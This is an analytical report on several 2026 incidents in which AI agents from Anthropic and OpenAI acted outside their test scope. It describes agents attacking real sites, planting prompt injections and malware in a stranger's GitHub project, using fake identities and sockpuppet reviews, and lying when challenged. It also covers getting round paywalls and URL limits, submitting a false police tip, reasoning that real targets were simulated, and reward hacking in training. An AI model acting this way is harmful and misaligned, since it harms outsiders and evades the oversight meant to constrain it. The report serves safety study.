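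It admitted its mistake more readily than Mythos 5. Asked later about its reasoning, it conceded at least some bias every time, and in 28% of answers it changed its mind and said that the internet was real. Anthropic also asked whether it would take its next step if it knew for certain that the target was real. It said no in 225 of 300 answers, but in 210 of those it then continued with the task, usually by arguing that the target was simulated or by narrowing what it planned to do.

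The model was more willing to give up when it had permission. In one replay, the researchers told it that it could end the task with a command, without penalty, if the environment had failed. It did so every time, within four turns of discovering that its target was gone. The early version of Opus 4.6 had tried to quit in a similar way, but its command did not work. Two of the four incidents might have ended harmlessly if the models had been given a working way to stop.

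### The Opus models assumed they had permission

Opus 4.7 treated the website as real, not simulated. It wrote that the site had real users, and when Anthropic asked whether the company was real, it answered yes 89% of the time. It said 75% of the time that it was authorised to be there. The site was reachable from the test network and had the right name, so the model most often guessed that the organisers of the exercise had made an arrangement with a real company.

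Extra evidence that the business was real made little difference. When Anthropic added a registration record showing that the business was years old, Opus 4.7 acted against the site in about 67% of replays, compared with 69% before. A notice on the site saying that access was not permitted cut the rate to about 23%, and in nearly all of those replays the model only read material without changing anything. A firmer note in the user's instructions reduced the rate to zero.

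Opus 4.7 could work out that it had no permission, but it questioned who owned the site or whether it had authorisation in only 1.5% of replays. When researchers asked who had granted the authorisation and whether it covered a real company's live system, the model answered every time that its actions were not allowed.

Anthropic has studied the early version of Opus 4.6 less closely. That model never called its surroundings simulated either. It described its attacks as part of the exercise in 87% of its reasoning passages, raised the possibility of an unrelated victim in about 1%, and never asked whether it had permission.

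"Biased reasoning" describes Mythos 5 and the research model well, but the more basic failure of the two Opus models was that they did not check.

### Rebuilding the incidents in simulation

Seven runs were too few to show how often a model would behave like this, so Anthropic built a simulated version of the hacking test in which the model could only get the flag by going outside the permitted scope. An automated auditor simulated the environment's responses and tried to draw out bad behaviour. Anthropic counted a run as severely harmful if the model faked an identity, planted something malicious, deceived a person or broke into a third party's system.

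Mythos 5 did at least one of these things in 82% of 150 runs, compared with 31% of runs for Opus 5 and 33% for Mythos 5.1. A second set of scenarios gave the models ordinary programming and data tasks that they could not complete without probing or breaking out of a simulated sandbox.

| Model | Severely harmful action in the hacking test | Attempted escape in the sandbox tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 21% | 56% |
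| Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% |
| Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% |
| Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% |
| Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% |
| Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

Anthropic presents the results for Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 as an improvement. Both models did better than Mythos 5, but they took severely harmful actions more often than Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, two of the older models behind the real incidents. In the hacking test, Mythos 5 looks more like an exception than part of a steady trend. The sandbox tasks are better evidence of progress. Anthropic calls Mythos 5 the model most likely to try to escape in those tasks, although Sonnet 4.6 ranks higher in the company's own figures.

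It is hard to know what any of these rates mean for the real world, because whenever a model did something severely harmful in the hacking test, it had written, correctly, that the situation was fake in some way. In 76% of Mythos 5's harmful runs, it treated the whole environment as simulated, and in the other 24% it thought the infrastructure was real but the people were bots or actors. A well-behaved model might reasonably attack a target that it had correctly recognised as fake, especially if the messages from supposed humans read like a chatbot's, as Anthropic concedes they sometimes may.

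The auditor's efforts to provoke the models probably also raised the rates, so the comparison between models is more useful than the 82% itself. Anthropic warns that even the exact ranking depends on how the auditor works. Still, a model that attacks whenever it thinks nothing is real is dangerous if it is sometimes wrong about that, as Mythos 5 was.

The company also placed newer models at the turning points in the original transcripts. They usually chose a safer next step, and Mythos 5.1 did so consistently. But Opus 5 carried on nearly every time when it was placed at the point where the research model had begun attacking its neighbours.

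### The search for a cause in training

Anthropic found no single cause for the biased reasoning. It first measured the bias by running each model through 12 simulated scenarios, five times each, and having another model grade the results from 1 (best) to 10. Mythos 5 averaged about 4, while Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 scored below 2. Most older models did worse than Mythos 5, averaging roughly 4.5 to 5.9. Opus 4.6 had one of the worst scores but was far less likely than Mythos 5 to do severe harm in the hacking test, so biased reasoning, at least as Anthropic measures it, does not explain why Mythos 5 stands out on that test.

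Anthropic then searched its reinforcement learning records and flagged a mild form of biased reasoning in 3.4% of Mythos 5's training episodes early on and 2.0% near the end. Most often, the model justified breaking a rule by reasoning that the tests would not check. The decline suggests that training was not rewarding the habit, which should otherwise have become more common.

In about 0.025% of episodes, Mythos 5 excused reckless or dishonest behaviour by saying that nothing was real. These cases were concentrated in tasks on mock websites where a fault had removed the intended solution. The model guessed passwords, reset other people's accounts and, in one case, bought a ticket with a colleague's card. The websites were in fact fake. Anthropic suspects that models trained mostly in simulations learn to assume they are in one whenever they are unsure, but it has not tested this directly.

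There is better evidence that leaving out certain training tasks may have contributed. Anthropic had developed tasks that a legitimate obstacle made impossible, and it rewarded the model only for accepting failure. It trained one version of Mythos 5 with these tasks and one without. Staff found the version without them much more usable, and there was weak evidence that the tasks made a model lazy, so Anthropic released that version even though it scored slightly worse on alignment tests. It now calls this a mistake. In a later experiment, it took Mythos 5 from midway through training and trained it further with a wider range of such tasks. The resulting model's average bias score was about 2.8, compared with 4.1 for the released model.

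#### Eighty exploitable tasks

Anthropic also investigated the question by trying to create a badly behaved model. It trained an Opus-class model on 80 real training environments in which a model could earn rewards by cheating. Models had already exploited some of these in real training runs, and reviewers had found the others to be vulnerable.

According to Anthropic, the resulting model was strongly motivated to get high scores. In simulations based on the summer's incidents, it broke out of its sandbox and attacked internal systems and outsiders. It also tampered with its own reward and repeatedly tried to get around safety monitoring to cheat. In a simplified version of the Hugging Face attack, it attacked the site in 38% of runs, while none of the eight ordinary Claude models tested did so. The same model did not behave this badly before the extra training, which is good evidence that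 the training caused the change.

The experiment provides weaker evidence about Mythos 5, because that model's training included far fewer tasks that rewarded cheating and it did not carry out the simulated Hugging Face attack. Anthropic thinks flaws in training were at least partly responsible for the incidents, but not the only cause.

Anthropic had known for months that such flaws were getting through. In February 2026 it discarded three days of Mythos Preview's training after seeing signs of reward hacking. The model had begun writing notes to a "reviewer" on tasks where nobody had mentioned one. By spring, the company was producing training environments faster than it could check them. It also found that some runs had accidentally trained models on their own chain of thought, which might teach them to hide their reasoning.

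In April, Anthropic froze all changes to its main training environments for about a month. It flagged more than 10% of the environments for problems such as reward hacking, broken tasks and misconfigurations, and reinstated those only after repairs. Some flawed environments still got through, partly because human reviewers had dismissed correct warnings as false alarms.

### How much the false prompt explains

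There is a good case that Anthropic's prompt was a main cause. The company told Claude that it had no internet access, and Claude then found what looked like the internet. A model that trusts its developer could explain the contradiction by supposing that what it found was an elaborate simulation. In July, Anthropic conceded that Claude might have acted differently if the prompt had said there was internet access. It also thought Claude would probably not have gone online if the prompt had made clear which systems were in scope. In August, Anthropic still listed the test set-up among the causes, and asked outside testers to phrase limits as instructions ("You should not access the internet") instead of claims about the environment.

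The prompt contained a false statement and set no limits. The false statement may explain why Mythos 5 and the research model kept explaining away signs that the internet was real. It does not explain well the behaviour of Opus 4.7, which recognised that the website was real, or of the early Opus 4.6, which never claimed to be in a simulation. The lack of limits could have contributed to all four incidents. The resampling supports this, since clear instructions stopped Opus 4.7 every time and Mythos 5 most of the time. Anthropic does not report any replay in which it removed only the false sentence, which would be the most direct test of how much that sentence mattered.

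Mythos 5 also took unsanctioned actions without Anthropic's prompt. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) covers a test in which UK AISI deliberately gave the model internet access. Mythos 5 took such actions in nine of 43 runs. It often justified them by treating real targets as simulated, according to Kumari, in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*. This justification evidently did not come from a false statement about the internet.

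Better prompts help newer models more than they help Mythos 5. In November, Anthropic published results from Siren, a test that gives models routine tasks in deliberately weakened sandboxes. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Tests Whether AI Agents Can Be Tempted To Go Rogue* (2026) quotes the company as saying that recent models crossed the sandbox boundary in about 2% of cases or fewer when the prompt described the sandbox and its rules. Clubic's *Anthropic a tendu 1 700 pièges à Claude pour voir s'il s'échappe* reports that Mythos 5 crossed it in nearly a quarter of cases with the same instructions. A clear list of permitted systems would probably have kept Opus 4.7 away from the real business. Mythos 5 would have needed the list too, but might well have found a reason to ignore it.

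## The UK government's test that reached real people

In a test that UK AISI ran from July 25 to 28, 2026, the prompt told Mythos 5 which simulated networks it could attack and named several systems it could not. In one run, the model still tried to trick a real software developer into accepting malicious code. The institute had deliberately given its agents internet access, whereas at Irregular someone had left a connection open by mistake.

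### A routine test with an open connection

The institute ran seven models on two cyber ranges to compare a new range with one it already used. Of the 122 runs, 43 used Mythos 5 and 35 used GPT-5.6 Sol. According to OpenAI, the agents had to break into three connected simulated environments and retrieve a final flag. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, by institute researchers Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), reprints the agents' general instructions. The instructions described the model as a contestant in a hacking competition, allowed it to install any software it needed and included the advice "Don't give up if your first approach doesn't work".

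Both riskier settings were normal at the time. Developers let UK AISI, as a trusted partner, switch off their classifiers, and other testers did the same. Anthropic confirms that internet access was standard in the institute's cyber tests, which were meant to match real attack conditions. The institute relied on virtual machines to keep the agents away from its own systems, and no agent tried to break out of them.

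The open internet connection is harder to justify than the missing classifiers. UK AISI says it already used fine-grained network controls in all its other evaluations, so the agents it had told to hack had the most freedom online. Willison was surprised that the institute had no network sandboxing at all for this test. He thought attacks on real targets were to be expected with the classifiers off too.

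UK AISI counted 19 unsanctioned actions, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol. Most of them were part of a single long attack, so the total makes the problem look more widespread than it was. The number of runs with unsanctioned actions is a better guide. Mythos 5 took such actions in nine of its 43 runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in one of its 35. The other five models took none in 44 runs combined, but an average of about nine runs each is too few to prove much.

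### An attack on a stranger's project

After failing to get into the range, Mythos 5 started searching GitHub for words connected with the exercise's theme. It found a real open-source project and wrongly decided that the project was part of the exercise. It then planned a supply-chain attack, in which an attacker hides malicious code in software that the intended victim will install. If a machine in the range ran the project's code, Mythos 5 would gain access to the range.

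It first filed a bug report containing hidden instructions for AI coding assistants, a technique called prompt injection. It then disguised a code change containing malware as a crash fix. It emailed both project maintainers under invented names and sent files through an online transfer service. It also posted a fake automated message to convince the next AI agent that the change was approved and only needed merging.

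A GitHub user warned publicly that the change contained malware. The agent falsely claimed in reply that the change did not download or run anything. It then used a second account to post a supposed review that found no problem, and thanked that account for its "independent verification". It had planned to leave a few minutes between the posts so they would not look coordinated. It also edited its earlier posts to make them seem harmless and considered starting again under another name. UK AISI's timeline of the run covers 34.5 hours.

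In 2023, GPT-4 gave the TaskRabbit worker a single made-up excuse, using a false identity that the testers had supplied. Mythos 5 invented its own identities and kept up the deception after someone challenged it, and no researcher read its messages before they went out. Scientific American reports that UK AISI called the Mythos 5 case its clearest example of an agent using sustained, "potentially deceptive" behaviour against a real person without being told to. The institute presumably wrote "potentially" because it was not sure the agent knew the person was real.

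### What one agent left for the next

Agents in separate runs also found each other online. One left public messages on GitHub offering to collaborate, with directions for reusing the accounts and files it had set up, and later agents accepted. Herald Business' *AI agents met on the real internet* describes an agent that posted an access token for a GitHub account on a public notepad. Other agents started using the account, and one of them wrote rules for sharing it. Agents were to conserve the account's hourly quota of requests, add to shared files instead of overwriting them, and wait ten minutes between changes.

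GPT-5.6 Sol's two unsanctioned actions were milder. It found a GitHub token that another company's agent had left in public and used it to look for a link between GitHub and the range. While doing so, it tried to recover accounts and get around request limits, and it registered with outside network services. It also made a server reachable from the public internet that contained attack code for a known flaw in the range's software. The set-up did not work, and OpenAI has no evidence that any outside system contacted the server.

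The first of these actions shows that separating the runs inside the institute's network was not enough, because even agents from different companies can leave things for each other on a public website they can all reach. According to Herald Business, both models also got past CAPTCHA puzzles, which GPT-4 had needed a hired human to solve three years earlier.

### Discovery on the fourth day

On the morning of July 28, at 10:56 according to Herald Business, UK AISI's security monitoring flagged data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. The testers began reviewing the agent's actions within minutes and soon found the malicious code change. They stopped all related tests, isolated the machines and disabled internal access to the most capable models. They ended every run within an hour of the alert.

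The response was fast, but the unsanctioned activity had started on July 25. Discovery also depended partly on luck. Nobody was watching the agents' actions as they happened, and the activity was noticed because the agent had used Tor to get around a restriction on GitHub, and the Tor traffic stood out. An agent that sent the same emails and code over an ordinary connection might have continued until its run ended.

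People outside the institute prevented harm. A maintainer saw that the code was malicious and refused it. A member of the public also suspected it and opened it only in an isolated environment meant for such code. The agent briefly had access to that environment, so its malware did run on a stranger's system, but it could do little there. UK AISI found no real-world harm, but acknowledged that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided, through human vigilance rather than any technical barrier. The institute worked with GitHub to remove what the agents had left and to notify the users they had contacted. It informed OpenAI on August 3 and published its report the next day.

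### The causes that the institute names

UK AISI gives the agents' persistence as the first cause. The agents had a difficult objective and kept looking for a way in, and some of the ways they found involved deceiving people, which nobody had told them to do.

A mistake by the testers made this worse. In a number of runs, an error in the prompt led the agent to conclude that it could not solve the task within the permitted scope. It could then give up or break the rules, and its instructions had told it not to give up. But some agents misbehaved in runs where they had everything they needed to solve the task as intended, so the faulty prompt can't be the whole explanation. It is hard to tell how much the prompt contributed, because UK AISI's public summary does not give the number of misbehaving agents that had it, or the number that had it and behaved well.

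The institute also blames its own instructions. It told the agents which simulated networks they could attack, but not what they could do on the internet. This was an omission, though a smaller one than in Anthropic's tests. A human contractor given a list of permitted networks would be very unlikely to conclude that they could send malware to strangers.

The fourth cause is the lack of monitoring designed for the test. Such monitoring could have flagged or blocked the attack in progress. UK AISI has since added it and tightened its network controls.

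Anthropic accepts that its model was also at fault. In August it attributed this incident, like its own, to poor operational security combined with motivated reasoning (which it later called biased reasoning) and a willingness to take harmful actions. UK AISI also looked for motivated reasoning in experiments it published in October.

### Whether Mythos 5 knew the target was real

At the time of its first report, UK AISI could not say when, or whether, the agent had understood that it was acting in the real world. In its reasoning, the agent at first thought that the entire internet might be part of the simulation. Later it decided that GitHub was probably real, and during the attack it noted that the consequences would therefore be real too. But it also kept calling the maintainers "personas", as if someone had made them up for the exercise.

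Mythos 5's own notes probably strengthened this idea. When a run grows too long for the context window, the testing software has the model summarize its work so far and continue from the summary. Mythos 5's summary described real people as "personas" and parts of the real internet as simulated, so the model resumed with its earlier guess stated as fact.

Järviniemi and colleagues used these summaries for their main experiment. They took one from just before Mythos 5 submitted the code change, replaced the misleading words with neutral ones and added up to 16 further corrections. The corrections included statements that the maintainers were not authorised targets and that the attack would affect real people. They then either let the model continue in a simulation without internet access or asked it directly about its target.

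After about four corrections, Mythos 5 usually answered that the attack would harm a real person and was out of scope, but even after all 16 corrections it still attacked in every replay. The researchers then added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", and Mythos 5 attacked in three of 25 replays.

Järviniemi and colleagues stress that even this warning did not always work. That is worrying, but the drop from every replay to 12% is just as important. The 16 corrections had already stated that the model's target was real and out of scope, which had no effect, while a direct order stopped the model most of the time. This supports Anthropic's advice to testers to phrase limits as instructions, and suggests one plain instruction about outsiders in the original prompt might have prevented much of the incident.

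One weakness of the experiment is that the edited summary still listed the attack among the model's next steps, so a model might continue just because it follows its own notes. This may help explain why most of the other models also continued the attack. Opus 4.8, Opus 5, Mythos 5.1, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol all frequently attacked in situations where, if asked, they said that a real person would be harmed. Only Opus 5.5 never attacked. When the researchers instead asked simply whether the maintainer was real, they found a clear gap between what a model said and what it did only in Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5.

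Mythos 5 stands out more in Anthropic's replays. Kumari reports that it began the GitHub attack in 83% of them, compared with 0–13% for three other models. In another Anthropic experiment, it continued in 98% of cases after being told that it was harming people, according to the Bulgarian news site Dir.bg's *AI модел продължил кибератака въпреки предупреждения за вреда на хора*.

#### Bad arguments for carrying on

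Järviniemi and colleagues studied how Mythos 5 justified itself by asking it whether the maintainer was real and checking its answers for 15 kinds of invalid argument. In 90% of answers, it cited a file in the project that gives instructions to Claude as a sign that the maintainer was a planted AI agent. Many human developers keep such a file because they use Claude to write code. In 34%, it argued that the exercise had to be solvable, so its designers must control the maintainer. That argument is circular because it assumes that the attack was the intended solution. In 12%, it treated the date, 2026, as evidence of a simulation, although that was the actual year.

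All the invalid arguments that the researchers found favoured the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated, and they consider this a sign of motivated reasoning. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the maintainer was real. A model arguing that the maintainer was real would have had good arguments available and less need for bad ones.

A more convincing result comes from 25 replays with all 16 corrections in place, in which the researchers questioned Mythos 5 after every turn. The longer Mythos 5 had been attacking, the more often it said that the maintainer was simulated. A second model, Opus 5, reviewed what Mythos 5 had seen during those turns. Opus 5 judged that the new evidence pointed away from any link between the maintainer and the exercise in 18 of the replays, and found evidence for a link in only one. So Mythos 5 became more confident that the maintainer was simulated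 while the evidence pointed the other way. Anthropic saw a similar drift in the malicious package case.

Reasoning of this kind can also mislead a monitor that relies on it. Anthropic says its internal systems would have flagged the behaviour immediately, according to The Indian Express' *UK’s AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people*. That may be true of this attack, since creating fake accounts and emailing strangers is fairly conspicuous. But in the malicious package case, Mythos 5's reasoning would probably have misled one of Anthropic's monitors.

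These experiments cannot establish what Mythos 5 believed in July, because they took place in simulations and depend heavily on what the model wrote about itself. They do show that its belief matters less than it first seemed to. Mythos 5 did not stop once it had the facts, as a model would if it attacked only because it mistook a person for a simulation.

The evidence so far comes from UK AISI, which ran the test, and the company that made the model, and the two shared their findings as they worked. UK AISI is giving METR the transcripts for an independent review.

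### The same attack in 100 other exercises

One bad run might have been a fluke, so Järviniemi and colleagues also wrote 100 simulated hacking exercises. Each had a target that was clearly in scope and began with a summary of failed attempts to solve the task. They measured how often a model attacked someone unconnected with the exercise, such as the maintainer of a public software project. When a model held back, they classified the main reason it gave in its chain of thought.

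| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider | Main reason for holding back |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |
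| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |

GPT-5.5 never tried to deliver malicious code, but mostly because it did not identify a workable way to do so. A more capable model with the same tendencies might try. Opus 4.8's rate is probably an underestimate, because it reasoned at such length that it ran out of context in 153 of its 200 runs, often before it could have finished an attack.

GPT-6 Astra's result is difficult to interpret because in 89% of its runs the model correctly stated that the results of its commands were fabricated, and it might behave differently on the real internet. Järviniemi and colleagues still think testers should count such behaviour as important evidence. In July, Mythos 5 had also called its surroundings simulated, but it was wrong.

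The newest Claude models may have had low rates because they thought someone was checking. They often suspected that the exercise was a test of their alignment, while Mythos 5 raised this possibility in only 2% of runs. Järviniemi and colleagues say they cannot tell how much of the improvement is genuine. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and the institute disagree about whether better training or awareness of the test explains the improvement.

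## Test agents acting on public websites

UK AISI had connected its agents to the internet so that they could hack more realistically. Developers also run tests online that have nothing to do with hacking, in which a model looks up data, fills in forms or identifies the place in a photograph. On October 9, 2026, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had misbehaved in tests like these and in the company's own daily work. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) lists four kinds of unintended action:

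- running commands on a server through a basic software flaw
- submitting sensitive forms on real websites
- getting around restrictions on data that required a token or a fee
- using link-shortening services to get past a limit on one of Claude's own tools.

Federal, state and local agencies in the United States ran some of the websites.

Most of the cases came from the transcript review that Anthropic began in July. *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the company started with hacking tests, which should have been offline, and later added tests it had deliberately put online. Anthropic first looked for incidents as serious as the break-ins from Irregular's test range, found none, and then looked for milder ones.

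### Models that met a restriction

Anthropic calls most of this behaviour persistence. The Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia crime website* (2026) quotes the company's definition, which covers cases where Claude cannot complete a task as given and "works around a restriction instead of stopping".

In the most extreme case, Claude Mythos Preview ran its own commands on a university's server during an evaluation. It had to carry out a scientific analysis and tried to use the university's public online tool, which returned an error. The model then searched the site, found a script with a security flaw, and used the flaw to finish the calculation on the server, as Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* describes.

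In another evaluation, Claude Mythos 5 had to work out where a photograph was taken. It tried to narrow down the location with a local government's property map, but it could not click through the map as a person would. The site sends every visitor's browser a settings file containing working access tokens, and Mythos 5 used these to query the map's server directly. A different site requires visitors to accept its terms before they can get the data. Mythos 5 used one of that site's own applications to accept the terms on the model's behalf, according to ITmedia's *「警察に虚偽情報を送信」 Claudeが“軽微な違反”をやりたい放題* (2026).

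Anthropic limits the length of URLs in some of the tools that fetch web pages for Claude, partly to prevent injection attacks. Several models, including Mythos 5 and Claude Opus 5, got around this limit with free link shorteners. Rijo reports that the operator of one such service, da.gd, contacted Anthropic.

These cases differ in seriousness. Running commands on a university's server without permission is a small break-in, even if the purpose was a harmless calculation. The map's tokens were in a file sent to anyone who opened the page, so it is debatable how much they restricted access.

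In one of the detailed cases, an Anthropic researcher was using Mythos 5 internally for a statistics project that needed public data, which a state agency sells. The agency's dashboard gives a token to any visitor, and the model requested one and queried the database without paying. On October 25, just over a week before the midterm elections, Anthropic confirmed that the state was Georgia and that the data were total voter counts. The Business Times' *Anthropic's Claude accessed Georgia state vote count data behind paywall* (2026) reports Anthropic's assurance that Claude did not enter the voter registration system or change any voting records.

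An Anthropic spokesperson said that nobody had asked the model to request the token. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Claude AI Bypassed Georgia Vote Data Paywall Without Human Authorisation* also reports that an anonymous source told Axios that Anthropic had told Georgia and the White House about the incident weeks earlier. The source said that White House officials had urged the state to make the incident public sooner, but that it did not.

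### Practice forms and real ones

An unreleased research model was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a government form. When the copy failed to load or the model accidentally closed it, the model went to the real government website and submitted the real form. Mint's *Anthropic's AI agents go rogue* reports that this happened several times in the same evaluation.

In a separate test, Claude Haiku 4.5 was supposed to fill out a form and stop before submitting it. It submitted the form several times because it expected another confirmation page.

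News outlets later reported that an Anthropic agent had sent 20 incomplete visa applications through the State Department's website. According to HuffPost Greece's *AI agent της Anthropic υπέβαλε 20 αιτήσεις για βίζα στις ΗΠΑ* (2026), it sent one in May and 19 in August, and none were processed. The research model probably sent them, since Haiku 4.5 wrote to the Philadelphia police and EconoTimes' *Anthropic Revises AI Evaluations After Visa Applications, False Homicide Tip* (2026) attributes the applications to a different model.

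The August applications are more troubling because Anthropic had already announced its first break-ins by then, yet a test agent could still submit applications on a real visa site.

### The Philadelphia tip

Haiku 4.5 is one of Anthropic's cheaper models, and the public could already use it. In July, Anthropic had it invent example tasks for randomly selected web pages and then carry them out. One of the pages was on PhillyUnsolvedMurders.com, where the Philadelphia police collect information about unsolved killings.

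At 11:27 p.m. on July 18, the model submitted a tip about one of the cases. The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* reprints the text, in which the model claims to have seen "someone matching the description" near a street named on the page. The page described no suspect. The model asked the police to get in touch but left the optional name and contact fields blank.

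Anthropic's instructions told Haiku 4.5 never to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but they did not rule out submitting forms. A person would probably have understood that a made-up witness statement in a murder case was off limits, but the word "destructive" does not make that obvious. Anthropic thinks, from the transcript, that the model was producing example content and not trying to deceive anyone, although the police received what looked like a statement from a witness. Anthropic says further analysis may change its view, which is plausible because the model's only task was to make up examples.

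The tip went to a spam folder and never reached the department's Real-Time Crime Center, which reviews tips. The police learned of it only when Anthropic told them, and they found no sign that anyone had entered their systems. Police spokesperson Eric Gripp explained in PhillyVoice's *Anthropic AI model submitted false tip about a homicide case* (2026) that a person has to review every tip before investigators follow it up, and that investigators then look for other evidence. A false accusation was therefore unlikely to get far in an investigation, and the more realistic harm was wasted police time. Gripp added that these safeguards do not make it less serious for an AI system to pose as someone with knowledge of a homicide.

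The police also objected to how late they learned of the tip. Anthropic discovered it on September 28, 72 days after the model sent it, and notified the department on October 7. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic under fire as AI model submits false homicide tip* (2026) quotes the police calling the "two-month delay in detecting and reporting the incident" unacceptable. Anthropic representatives met police officials on October 8. The representatives said the company had ended the automated test and added another check for future tests.

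Most of the delay came before Anthropic detected the incident. Its review had begun with tests that were supposed to be offline, and this one was online by design. The company then took nine more days to tell the police. According to ITmedia, Anthropic says it notified them on October 8, after finishing its technical checks. But the company knew which website had received the form and could have sent a short warning before working out the details.

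### Harm without an attack

In Irregular's tests, Anthropic had asked Claude to attack something and told it that it was offline, but Anthropic did neither in the Philadelphia test. Haiku 4.5 used the police tip form as designed to submit a false tip. A form on a live website delivers whatever the visitor types, and the agency that receives it cannot tell that it came from a test.

Several protections against hacking accidents are less useful in tests on public websites. A list of permitted systems would not have kept Haiku 4.5 away from the police site, because the test deliberately sent the model to random pages. A monitor that looks for attacks would have detected only text being entered in a text box. In August, Anthropic announced a classifier that blocks a model when it tries to escape a test environment, probes it aggressively or unexpectedly gains internet access, but in these tests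 internet access was expected.

A ban on submitting forms would have addressed the problem more directly if software had enforced it. An instruction alone was not enough for Haiku 4.5 in the other form test, where it misjudged which click was the last one. Practice copies also help, but the research model's submissions show that they offer weak protection when the model can still reach the real form.

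Persistence does not explain the tip either, since the model was completing its task without difficulty. Anthropic says that many of the cases began with unclear or impossible tasks. Training a model to stop when it gets stuck might have prevented the intrusion on the university's server, but it would not have prevented the tip.

### An unknown rate and a disputed impact

Anthropic has not said how often its models worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Rijo points out that its report doesn't give the number of incidents, the number of transcripts reviewed or the share of runs affected. Calculating a rate would also require the number of runs in which a model met the same obstacle and gave up. The 20 visa applications show that the behaviour happened more than once, but with hundreds or thousands of runs per task, as ITmedia reports, even behaviour that occurs several times could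 be rare.

Anthropic describes the real-world impact as "minimal" and considers the cases much less severe than the earlier break-ins. This fairly describes the known results. No investigator acted on the tip, the visa applications did not progress, and the data from Georgia and the property map were public. To the company's knowledge, none of the cases involved customer data or its own internal systems. But the outcome in Philadelphia was partly due to the tip landing in the police's spam folder, which Anthropic had no part in.

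The White House used much stronger language. In The Business Times' *Anthropic reports new AI misbehaviour on government sites and fake police tip*, the Super Intelligence Force, a new government unit that oversees AI, calls the incidents "unauthorised and fraudulent use of government and other systems". "Fraudulent" fits the false tip better than a query to a public map, but even for the tip it implies an intent that Anthropic did not find. "Unauthorised" is hard to dispute, at least for the university's server.

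Another objection is that the disclosed cases may be only a fraction of the total. Mint cites an AI expert who told Reuters that leading companies have probably had other incidents they have not detected or disclosed. Anthropic's review gives some support to the possibility of undetected incidents, because it is unfinished. The company is still scanning a much larger set of lower-risk transcripts, its internal use of Claude, and training environments with internet access, and it plans to report any new cases it finds.

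OpenAI has had the same problem as Anthropic. It confirmed in September that its agents had interfered with websites of the Commerce Department and the Securities and Exchange Commission, according to Engadget's *Anthropic says its AI agents tried to break into government websites*. Developers compare their models on public web-search tests that run on the live internet by default.

### The suspension of internet access

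Anthropic had already turned off live internet access for its hacking tests and some other high-risk tests. On October 9 it did the same for all its internal evaluations, until it can confirm that its security and monitoring reliably catch behaviour like this. It dropped some public tests, moved others offline and rebuilt the tasks in others so that they do not lead to live websites. It also heavily restricted what Claude can do with its tool for fetching web pages.

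Anthropic has built software that detects and blocks the kinds of actions described in its report. In a test on the reported cases, the software blocked all of them. This is a modest result because the company already knew what those cases looked like. Anthropic evidently wants more evidence too, since it suspended internet access. It is also repairing or removing training environments that reward models for getting around restrictions. The Tribune's *Anthropic restricts internet access in internal AI evaluations after Claude bypasses safeguards* reports that the company is extending its alignment training from coding to web search and computer use.

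The suspension applies to evaluations, so it would not have prevented the Georgia case. For internal use, Anthropic is relying on the blocking software and the restricted tools. According to Search Engine Journal, the software runs during most evaluations and internal agent work with the company's frontier models. It is unclear whether those include smaller models such as Haiku 4.5. Anthropic announced no changes to web access in the products it sells.

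The suspension is probably still in effect. As of early December, Anthropic appears to have neither announced an end to it nor reaffirmed it. On December 5, EconoTimes still described tighter controls on live connections during tests. It reported that Anthropic had switched off "some" live web capabilities, which is less than October's complete ban, but the article mostly retells that month's events and is weak evidence of any change. Anthropic set no date for restoring access and did not say how reliable its monitoring would have to be.

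## What the incidents have in common and where they differ

Seven of the 2026 cases have public records detailed enough to compare. The table leaves out several others, such as the RubyGems attack, because the companies have said less about them. It also leaves out an episode in which OpenAI's agents hijacked a German-language wiki and other sites. OpenAI chose not to disclose that episode until Reuters reported it, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic reports fourth cybersecurity incident with early version of Claude*.

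| Case | Internet access | How the agent left its scope | Could it solve the task? | Agents | Who noticed, and how soon | Known harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | Meant to be off | Exploited unknown flaws in a package server | Often not: OpenAI's models never solved 198 of 898 tasks | About 700 | Hugging Face, within 2.5 days; OpenAI made the link after 9 | Control of servers; theft of private code and some data |
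| Early Opus 4.6 | Left on by mistake | Used a password it found on an outsider's machine | No: it had cut off its own target | 1 | Anthropic, after about 7 months | Administrator access; exposure of one person's data |
| Opus 4.7 | Left on by mistake | Attacked a company with nearly the same name as its target | Unknown | 4, in separate runs | Anthropic, after up to 4 months | Theft of user data; deletion of an account |
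| Research model | Left on by mistake | Attacked its target's network neighbours | No: the target had shut down | 1 | Anthropic, after 3 to 8 weeks | Break-in at one company's application |
| Mythos 5's package | Left on by mistake | Published malware in a public library | Possibly, by this route | 1 | PyPI, within an hour; Anthropic, after up to 4 months | Malware on 15 systems; access to one company's database |
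| UK AISI test | On by design | Tried to slip malware into a stranger's project | Yes, but faulty prompts sometimes suggested otherwise | 10, in separate runs | UK AISI, on the fourth day | Malware ran briefly in an outsider's isolated environment |
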